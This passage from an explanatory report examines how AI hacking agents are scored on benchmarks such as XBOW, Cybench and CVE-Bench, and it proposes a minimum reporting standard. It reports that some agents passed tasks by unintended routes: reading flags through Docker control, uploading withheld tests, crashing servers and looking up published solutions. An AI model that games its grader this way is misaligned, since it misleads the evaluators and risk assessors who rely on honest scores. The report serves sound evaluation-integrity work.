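| PentestGPT V2 | Claude Opus 4.5, thinking mode | Not stated | 104, repairs not stated | Best of three | 91% (mean 89%) |
| Shannon Lite | – | Source code, with hints removed from the tasks | 104, modified | – | 96.15% (100 tasks) |
| Plain Codex | GPT-5 | Web address, with host and Docker hidden | 104, of which about 40 repaired | Average of two | 67.3% |
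| Plain Codex | GPT-5.2 | Same | Same | Average of two | 79.8% |
| Plain Codex | GPT-5.5 | Same | Same | Average of two | 92.3% |
| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | Web address, with a rule against browsing the host's files | 30 | Any of three | 63.3% (19 tasks) |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | Web address | 30 | One | 63.3% (19 tasks) |

David and Gervais don't give the number of attempts, but their total cost of $21.38 and average of $0.206 per attempt work out at 104 attempts, or one per task. The PentestGPT V2 paper reports 85% and 91% as the best of three trials in its text, with lower means, but as means in the caption of its results table. The table here follows the text, which is more specific.

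Several of these systems worked without source code, but they didn't all get the same information. MAPTA received each task's description, which occasionally hinted at the flaw, but David and Gervais withheld the labels naming the type of flaw. pwnkit's *XBOW Analysis* calls such descriptions standard practice and compares them to the scope document a human tester would get. Bouchari and colleagues gave their agents only the web address, and Dhakal and colleagues mention only a web address when describing their set-up. Deng and colleagues don't say whether their agents had descriptions or source code on XBOW.

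Host protection also varied. Bouchari and colleagues told their own agents not to browse the host's files, but a prompt rule doesn't block access as the jail around plain Codex does. They ran Claude Code from a local installation. They don't report that any agent opened a host file, so the evidence is incomplete but doesn't suggest that the counts are wrong.

It is also uncertain whether broken targets were repaired before each agent was tested. Two teams independently found that about 40 of the 104 targets no longer worked. Deng and colleagues mention no repairs, but at least 95 targets must have been running for PentestGPT V2 to solve 91% of the tasks. AWE could have solved its 54 even with 40 targets broken. But Jaswal and Baghel attribute AWE's failures to other causes, such as types of flaw it doesn't cover, so broken targets probably don't explain most of them.

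### Which pairs can be compared

The safest comparisons are between systems that one team tested in the same way. On XBOW, PentestGPT V2 scored 85% with GPT-5.2 and 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. PentestAgent, the best of the older scaffolds with the newer models, scored 61% and 60%. The access condition is unstated but was presumably the same for both systems, so it distorts this comparison less than it would one between papers. A leaked answer could still have helped one system more than the other. The older scaffolds also kept their own tools, so the gap can't be attributed to the new planning method alone.

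Deng and colleagues tested the parts of their scaffold separately, using GPT-5.2 in thinking mode. A bare version with a command line and a simple prompt solved 54% of the tasks. Better tools raised this to 68%, the planning method to 77% and the memory to 85%. The full scaffold therefore gained 31 points over the bare version, but only about 5 over plain Codex, which averaged 79.8% with GPT-5.2.

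PentestGPT V2's published architecture residual of 5.2 points is the difference between its best of three trials and the average of two Codex passes. With PentestGPT V2's mean score of 83% instead, the residual falls to 3.2 points, less than the five points at which Dhakal and colleagues consider a gap worth investigating. Thinking mode, access and repairs may also have differed between the two systems' runs. The scores are therefore consistent with a small advantage for PentestGPT V2 or with none.

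MAPTA's residual of 9.6 points over plain Codex is larger, but MAPTA had some help that Codex apparently lacked. It received the task descriptions, and David and Gervais ran GPT-5 in what they call high-effort configurations, while Codex used medium reasoning effort. They also didn't use MAPTA's three-part design on XBOW. They ran only the coordinator, which executed commands itself, and treated a captured flag as sufficient validation. They used the full team of agents for tests on real applications. The 9.6 points therefore aren't evidence that dividing the work between several agents helps on these tasks.

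MAPTA and AWE can be compared more fairly than most agents from separate papers, because both attempted all 104 tasks without source code. Their failures show that both solved 45 tasks, MAPTA alone solved 35, AWE alone solved 9 and neither solved 15. A split of 35 to 9 is very unlikely to be due to chance. To cancel MAPTA's lead, hints in the task descriptions would have to account for 26 of its solves, which seems implausible because such hints are only occasional. It is reasonable to conclude that MAPTA, as tested, solved more of the benchmark than AWE.

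AWE and MAPTA probably had different time limits, but this is unlikely to matter much. Jaswal and Baghel gave AWE ten minutes per task and state that this matched MAPTA's limit, yet David and Gervais report that MAPTA's attempts took up to 1,429 seconds, or almost 24 minutes. Few of MAPTA's solves can have needed more than ten minutes, because its successful attempts took a median of 96 seconds, compared with 509 seconds for its failed ones.

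The comparison doesn't show why MAPTA did better. Jaswal and Baghel conclude that architecture matters as much as the model's reasoning ability, partly because AWE solved 20 of the 23 cross-site scripting tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, while MAPTA solved 13 with GPT-5. But nobody ran AWE with GPT-5 or MAPTA with Claude Sonnet 4, so the effects of the model and the scaffold can't be separated. The AWE team tried three models in its scaffold, but only on a small practice website, and GPT-5 wasn't one of them.

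Results for other types of flaw are harder to compare because the two papers sort the tasks differently. David and Gervais report that MAPTA solved 6 of 8 command injection tasks and none of 3 blind SQL injection tasks. Jaswal and Baghel, who used MAPTA's published results without rerunning it, list 9 of 11 and 1 of 3 for the same categories. MAPTA's total is 80 in both papers. A comparison by category requires sorting the individual tasks the same way for both systems.

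Bouchari and colleagues report that their planner system and Claude Code each solved 19 of 30 tasks, but the planner system needed only one success in three runs at each task, while Claude Code had a single run. The planner system succeeded in 53 of its 90 runs, an average of 17.7 tasks per pass, so Claude Code was slightly ahead on a single attempt. Claude Code also used a different model. The team's own three designs are easier to compare because they all used GPT-5 and had three runs per task. Each solved 19 tasks at least once, but the simplest succeeded in 45 of 90 runs, the middle one in 50 and the planner system in 53.

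The score for XBOW's own system can't be reliably compared with any later score. David and Gervais write that MAPTA came within 7.7 points of it, but that XBOW's result can't be independently verified because its methods are unpublished. Later models may also have seen the tasks in training, since XBOW published them on 11 September 2024, after reporting its result. David and Gervais looked for online solutions and found none, which makes this less of a concern for MAPTA.

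De Moor's comparison with human testers is more useful because everyone attempted the same tasks. XBOW's system and the best of the five people both scored 85%, and the next best person scored 59%. The people had 40 hours in total, or about 23 minutes per task, and might have solved more with more time. XBOW's system took 28 minutes in total. De Moor doesn't say whether the system and the people had the same information about the targets.

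Shannon's 96.15% can't be ranked against the black-box scores, and Keygraph itself describes the comparison as "not apples-to-apples". Shannon had access to the source code, which should make the tasks easier, but the hints were removed, which should make them harder. Running Shannon on the same modified tasks without the source code would show how much the code contributed, and running MAPTA on them with the code would allow a direct comparison between the two systems.

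In *Benchmark · XBOW / XBEN*, Penetrify claims that its hacking agent solved all 104 tasks without source code. If that is correct, the agent solved more tasks than Shannon with less access, which would normally put it ahead. But the lead is only four tasks, Shannon faced a modified version of the benchmark, and the number of attempts behind each score is unconfirmed. Penetrify's figure is also a vendor's claim about its own product.

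The comparison between plain Codex with GPT-5.5 and PentestGPT V2 with Claude Opus 4.5 is a better-documented example. Codex averaged 92.3% with only a web address, while the best of three PentestGPT V2 trials reached 91%. Choosing the best trial favoured PentestGPT V2, and extra access, if it had any, should have helped it too. This suggests that the newer plain agent is at least about as good on these tasks. The models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the specialised scaffold is useless.

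### Real attackers use any route

P's 90 isn't comparable with Q's 80, even as a measure of which agent is better at using whatever it finds, because Q never had Docker control. Isolating the agents may seem artificial, since a real attacker would use any available route, including a badly secured Docker service. That is a good reason to test agents in a simulated company with such a service.

The route also has to exist in the situation the test imitates. A company might expose its own Docker service, but it wouldn't have a benchmark harness that stores the correct flag in a file.

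Researchers can address the objection by describing the attacker and giving every agent that attacker's access. Jaswal and Baghel describe an attacker who can only send web requests and has up to ten minutes for each part of a site, because of rate limits, the risk of detection and the cost of the model. David and Gervais tested MAPTA without source code on XBOW and with source code on ten open-source applications, where it found 19 vulnerabilities. They rightly report the two sets of results separately.

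XBOW made a similar distinction when it moved beyond benchmarks. In its account of how its system topped a bug-hunting leaderboard, XBOW says it supplied the source code when the system searched open-source projects for unknown flaws. It then entered the system in a competition against companies' live services to test it in a black-box setting. Each choice suits its targets, but the two sets of results don't belong in one ranking.

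### Risk assessors want the highest score

An attacker may have more time, money or information than the people assessing a new model's dangers, so a cautious assessor wants to know the most the model could achieve. That justifies a test with a generous budget, many attempts and, if the attacker might have it, the target's source code. The assessor can then use the result to estimate what a well-equipped attacker could do.

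An agent's highest score depends partly on how many access conditions and attempts the testers tried. If they test one agent under five conditions and another under only one, the first has four extra chances to produce a high score. A fair comparison of highest scores requires testing both agents under the same conditions, with the same number of attempts under each. Comparing the highest published score for each agent meets neither requirement.

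The assessor also needs to know how the agent obtained the flags. Of P's 90 flags, 25 came through Docker and 65 apparently came through attacks on websites. The 25 are a warning to anyone who gives an agent access to a Docker service, while website owners would overestimate their own risk if they relied on the 90 instead of the 65.

Mixed conditions can also hide an increase in danger. Suppose P is last year's agent, and this year's agent solves 85 tasks in isolation. A chart of the highest scores would show a drop from 90 to 85, although the new agent might be solving up to 20 more tasks by attacking the website. An assessor who relied on that chart could relax safeguards even though the agents had become better at hacking.

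## What a report must state so that others can repeat the test

Many cells in the table of XBOW results read "Not stated", so a team rerunning those tests wouldn't know which conditions to match. CAISI had this problem with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, when it gave its agents internet access and other testers didn't. It found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, so it discovered the mismatch only by reading transcripts that the other testers had posted.

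### Who has issued guidance

CAISI recommends that each benchmark's developers publish what an agent should be able to use, such as the internet, and which rules belong in the prompt. Testers would then start from the same access condition, and anyone who found a new loophole could propose a change. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, draws this recommendation from the audit, along with recommendations to review transcripts and close loopholes.

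CAISI is also writing general guidance, NIST AI 800-2, for its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first public draft came out on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The practices are voluntary and cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results, for agents as well as plain language models. One response to the draft, *NIST benchmark reliability*, argues that accuracy alone is not enough and that testers should treat reliability as a separate goal. A search found no final version. A final version may use a different name for the agency, since FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

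Nine countries and the European Union have also agreed on *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It mostly covers tests in which a model answers questions. Agent tests are formally out of scope, although the Network notes that many of the practices apply to them too. For scaffolds and sandboxes, which matter most here, the document refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, which is still a draft, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist.

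The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues tried out on CVE-Bench, is for people who build benchmarks. It mainly covers whether only an agent with the intended skill can solve a task, and whether a pass means that the agent succeeded. A run on a sound benchmark can still be flawed. Terminal-Bench kept its tests away from agents until the end, but the Pilot scaffold uploaded them anyway.

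Dhakal and colleagues wrote their checklist for papers about hacking scaffolds. It has six items:

- the exact model, its settings and the date of access
- the benchmark version, excluded tasks and repairs
- single-pass scores, the variation between passes and the two-pass union
- time, tokens, tool calls, budget, and the cost of successes and failures
- a plain coding agent with the same model as a baseline
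- enough transcripts to analyse failures

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, proposes that reports on any AI evaluation state at least the evaluation's purpose and method, the system and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest.

These documents largely agree that a report should state the model and settings and show uncertainty, but they differ on transcripts. The International Network wants testers to keep full logs, while CAISI encourages them to publish transcripts where they can. The documents cover access much less.

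| Guidance | Host and Docker | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Only under the general advice to document what agents may use | Remove leaked solutions and protect files used in scoring | Document whether agents should have internet access |
| International Network | Sandbox carefully | Watch for solution files left in the environment | Disable internet access where it isn't essential |
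| Dhakal and colleagues | No item | No item | No item |
| ISED | No item | No item | No item |

Most entries in the first two rows are advice on running a test, which a tester can follow without reporting it. Dhakal and colleagues reported hiding the host and the Docker socket from their agents, but another team could complete their checklist without stating whether its own agents had Docker control. None of the four lists includes host access or Docker control as a separate item to report.

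### A minimum report

The failures described so far suggest a longer list. A "commit" in the table identifies one exact saved version of a program's code.

| Item | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Who ran and paid for the test, and any stake in the result | Readers take a vendor's claim for an independent result |
| Model | Exact version, provider, settings, safeguards and dates of the runs | A scaffold gets credit for a newer model, or refusals look like lack of skill |
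| Scaffold | Version, tools, files it adds, and the tasks its developers tuned it on | The scaffold brings in answers that the benchmark had kept out |
| Benchmark | Commit, repairs, and excluded tasks with reasons | A score on an easier subset passes for a score on the whole |
| Host and Docker | Any account on the host, and any route to the Docker service | A flag read out of a container counts as web hacking |
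| Files | Everything the agent could read, including logs and settings | A leaked answer counts as skill |
| Network | Permitted destinations and the connections the agent actually made | A copied write-up counts as a discovery |
| Information | Source code, descriptions, hints and proofs of concept | Readers mistake a white-box result for a black-box one |
| Rules | The full wording of the prompt | Two agents follow different rules, and only one looks dishonest |
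| Budget | Limits on tokens, turns, time and money | An agent that ran out of budget looks incapable |
| Attempts | The number planned per task, and how refusals and crashes count | Success in any of five attempts beats a rival's single attempt |
| Scoring | What the grader checks, and whether unintended routes count | Crashing a server counts as exploiting a flaw |
| Transcript review | Who or what reviewed which runs, and what happened to suspect solves | Readers assume that all solves are clean |
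| Results | The outcome of every attempt at every task | Nobody can compare two agents task by task |

A report needs separate entries for the host, Docker, files and network because a container can be closed off from some of these and open to others. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, for example, the containers had a shared network. The entries should also describe what the testers checked, because a prompt can misstate the agents' access. Anthropic's prompt stated that agents had no internet access when they did. Before the first run, testers can work from inside the sandbox to try to reach the Docker socket, list the readable files and connect to an outside address, and then publish the output.

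The model's name is often not enough to identify what the testers ran. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save computing power. It also wants testers to state whether safeguards were on. GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals on Cybench show how much that detail can matter.

A dollar budget is ambiguous too. Dhakal and colleagues capped GPT-5.2 at $1.50 per task, but their harness enforced the cap with a placeholder price, and they calculated the real costs afterwards. Another team that applied the same cap at OpenAI's official price could stop its agents at a different point. A report can avoid this ambiguity by stating a token limit, or a dollar limit with the prices the harness used.

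A team that tunes its scaffold on a set of tasks and then reports the score on those same tasks will overstate how well the scaffold does on others. As a rule of thumb, the International Network recommends using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. For Cybench, that would leave between 8 and 12 tasks for the final result, so a single solve would move the score by at least 8 percentage points. For benchmarks this small, it seems better to tune on a different benchmark and report which one.

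CAISI's audit gives some idea of how much the scoring entry matters. Hamin and Edelman report that in at least 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs, agents passed by crashing the server without using the intended flaw. That is sixteen times the 0.3% for looking up answers on Cybench. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, so the ratio shouldn't be taken as general, but a report that describes internet access but not the grader could easily miss the larger problem.

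CAISI recommends that the prompt state all the rules the testers intend to enforce and no others. It now puts these rules in labelled blocks and tries to keep hints out of those blocks. A second team can then copy the rules exactly and see which sentences helped the agent and which restricted it.

### One result, reported twice

Suppose a company tests Trowel, an invented hacking agent, on GardenBench, an invented benchmark of 60 vulnerable websites. A complete entry might look like this.

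| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tester | Trowel's developer, which paid for the runs and sells the agent |
| Model | Model M, version of 2 September 2026, from its developer's own service; medium reasoning effort; safeguards on; runs from 14 to 16 September |
| Scaffold | Trowel 2.1 with its default prompt; command line and Python; adds no files to the sandbox; tuned on another benchmark |
| Benchmark | GardenBench, commit 4ab91e7; 58 of 60 tasks counted; two excluded because the known solution fails; four repairs, published |
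| Host and Docker | No account on the host; sandbox in a separate virtual machine; Docker socket unreachable when tested |
| Files | An empty working folder and the installed tools; flags, solutions and logs stored on the host |
| Network | The target, and a store of 200 checked software packages; all other connections blocked; contacted addresses published |
| Information | The site's address; no source code, description of the flaw or hints |
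| Rules | Any weakness in the website allowed; published solutions forbidden; full prompt released |
| Budget | 2 million tokens or 60 minutes per attempt, whichever runs out first |
| Attempts | Three per task, fixed in advance; two refusals counted as failures |
| Scoring | New random flag for each attempt; any route through the website counts; 104 of 111 solves used the intended flaw |
| Transcript review | Two reviewer models read every transcript; people read all flagged runs and 75 others. In one task, a repair had left the flag in a public folder. The testers removed it and reran all three attempts, and the new results replace the old ones |
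| Results | 37, 35 and 39 solves in the three passes, an average of 63.8% (95% interval 50.9% to 74.9%); 45 tasks solved at least once, 28 every time; outcome of each attempt published |

The company's website might reduce all this to "Trowel solves 78% of GardenBench". The figure is correct, because 45 is 78% of 58. But a reader who sees only the headline can no longer tell:

- how often the agent succeeds in one attempt, which is 63.8% of the time
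- how many tasks the testers left out, and why (45 solves would be 75% of all 60)
- whether the agent attacked the websites from outside, read their source code, looked up solutions or controlled Docker
- whether the prompt described the flaws
- what limits the agent worked under, and whether it would probably do better with more time
- whether every solve used the intended flaw
- whether anyone looked for shortcuts, and that the testers found and fixed a leak
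- which tasks the agent failed
- that the company selling the agent ran the test

The missing details could reverse a ranking. If a rival agent solved 42 of the 60 tasks in a single pass under the same access condition, and its developer reported 70%, Trowel's headline figure would be eight points higher. But the two tasks that Trowel's developer excluded are unsolvable, so the rival's 42 solves would all be among the remaining 58 tasks, on which Trowel averaged 37 solves per pass.

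The full entry also lets an outside team judge whether it has repeated the test successfully. Trowel had mixed outcomes on 17 tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 solves per pass. If the outside team gets 35 solves, chance could explain the difference. If it gets about 30 in every pass, some condition probably differs, and comparing the two tables of results would show which tasks to check. The team can do none of this if the provider has since withdrawn or changed that version of the model, which no report can prevent.

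### What developers and institutes disclose

In July 2026, Kouremetis and colleagues reported on the system cards or technical reports of the seven developers whose models they had tested. (A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities and risks at its release.) Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI evaluated hacking skill, but none of the four reported auditing those results for cheating. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu reported no hacking benchmarks.

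The four differed in what they published. OpenAI reported scores for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as measured, as did xAI for Grok 4.20. Google ran its own CTF challenges but disclosed no numerical scores. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model solved nearly all of Cybench and called the benchmark "saturated". For its next card, on Opus 4.7, Anthropic checked transcripts of software engineering tasks for cheating and excluded the cheated attempts from those scores, but it didn't do the same for the hacking tests.

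A developer may audit its results without reporting it, so these omissions don't prove that no audit took place. They also don't show that the scores were badly wrong. In the Dreadnode study, Opus 4.6 solved 20 of 23 Cybench tasks when it had no rule against shortcuts, including 15 cleanly. Under the strict rule, it solved 18, including 17 cleanly. Shortcuts therefore probably explain only a small part of its high score, but readers couldn't have learned this from the card. Outsiders had to run 69 attempts and check every transcript to find it out.

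Developers may have changed their practice since July. OpenAI's later report on GPT-6 Astra gives a rate of out-of-scope behaviour, but the rate comes from a separate test and doesn't show how many solves on an ordinary benchmark were clean. Workload is unlikely to be the main obstacle to an audit, since Anthropic covered far more runs than a typical benchmark test when it searched for agents that had attacked real organisations.

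Institutes have disclosed more about their checks. AISI and CAISI have described how they review transcripts, and METR has shown how much its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how suspect attempts are treated. Kouremetis and colleagues want all testers to publish the clean solve count next to the total. This would be a clear improvement if testers also defined "clean", since audits have defined it differently.

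### Solutions, attack methods and private tasks

Most of the minimum report contains nothing that an attacker or a future model could use. For example, a tester can state that an agent had no Docker access or had three attempts without revealing how to solve any task. Transcripts, prompts that describe flaws, and the tasks themselves are harder to publish safely.

Published transcripts let outsiders recheck results. SWE-bench's developers host the transcripts of the entries on its leaderboard. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, outsiders used those transcripts to measure the effect on the rankings. But published transcripts also reveal solutions, and some contain usable attacks on real software.

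ISED advises withholding safety-critical datasets, methods that would help malicious actors, and test sets that could end up in training data. It distinguishes between what testers share with the public, with trusted bodies such as governments, and with the model's developer. The case for secrecy varies between hacking benchmarks. Publishing another solution to an old competition puzzle adds hardly any danger when a dozen write-ups are already public. A working exploit for a widely used program that many people haven't updated is more dangerous, and it is better to give it to a trusted body than to post it on a public website.

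Dhakal and colleagues compromised by publishing a table of every attempt and a few redacted transcripts. Others can use these to run paired tests and recompute the score for any subset of tasks, but not to check where each flag came from. CAISI suggests releasing the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. Such a sample is a reasonable check on the sandbox, where a fault can affect every task, but a poor check on individual tasks. If a tester releases the transcripts for 6 of 60 tasks, chosen at random, and the agent could reach Docker in every task, readers have a good chance of noticing. If answers leaked in 10 tasks, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 68%. For a leak in a single task, the chance is only 10%.

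Testers could also let an outside reviewer read all the transcripts in confidence and publish the reviewer's findings. If the testers publish a hash of each transcript at the start, the reviewer can later confirm that nobody has altered the files. Reviewers need to know the intended solutions, and CAISI suggests that benchmark developers supply these in a standard format, if necessary, only on request.

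Private tasks are harder to handle because outsiders can't run them to repeat the test. AISI keeps its tasks private to protect them from training data, but other teams then have to trust the result. ISED recommends that testers describe how they made and validated such a dataset, and perhaps add synthetic examples. It also proposes publishing part of a benchmark and keeping the rest private as a control. If the two parts are equally hard and a model does much better on the public part, it has probably seen the public tasks or similar ones. ISED adds that the private part has to be large, because developers can generate new training data that resembles the published tasks.

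Another partial remedy is for outsiders to send their models to the private tasks. NIST (2026) has started AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers never see. Researchers can also submit their own datasets to learn how leading models perform on them, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the first models process images as well as text. A hacking version would have to run agents with their scaffolds against live targets and prevent them from copying the tasks out. It would give every participant the same access condition, but participants would still depend on the host to find any leaked flags because they couldn't inspect the targets.
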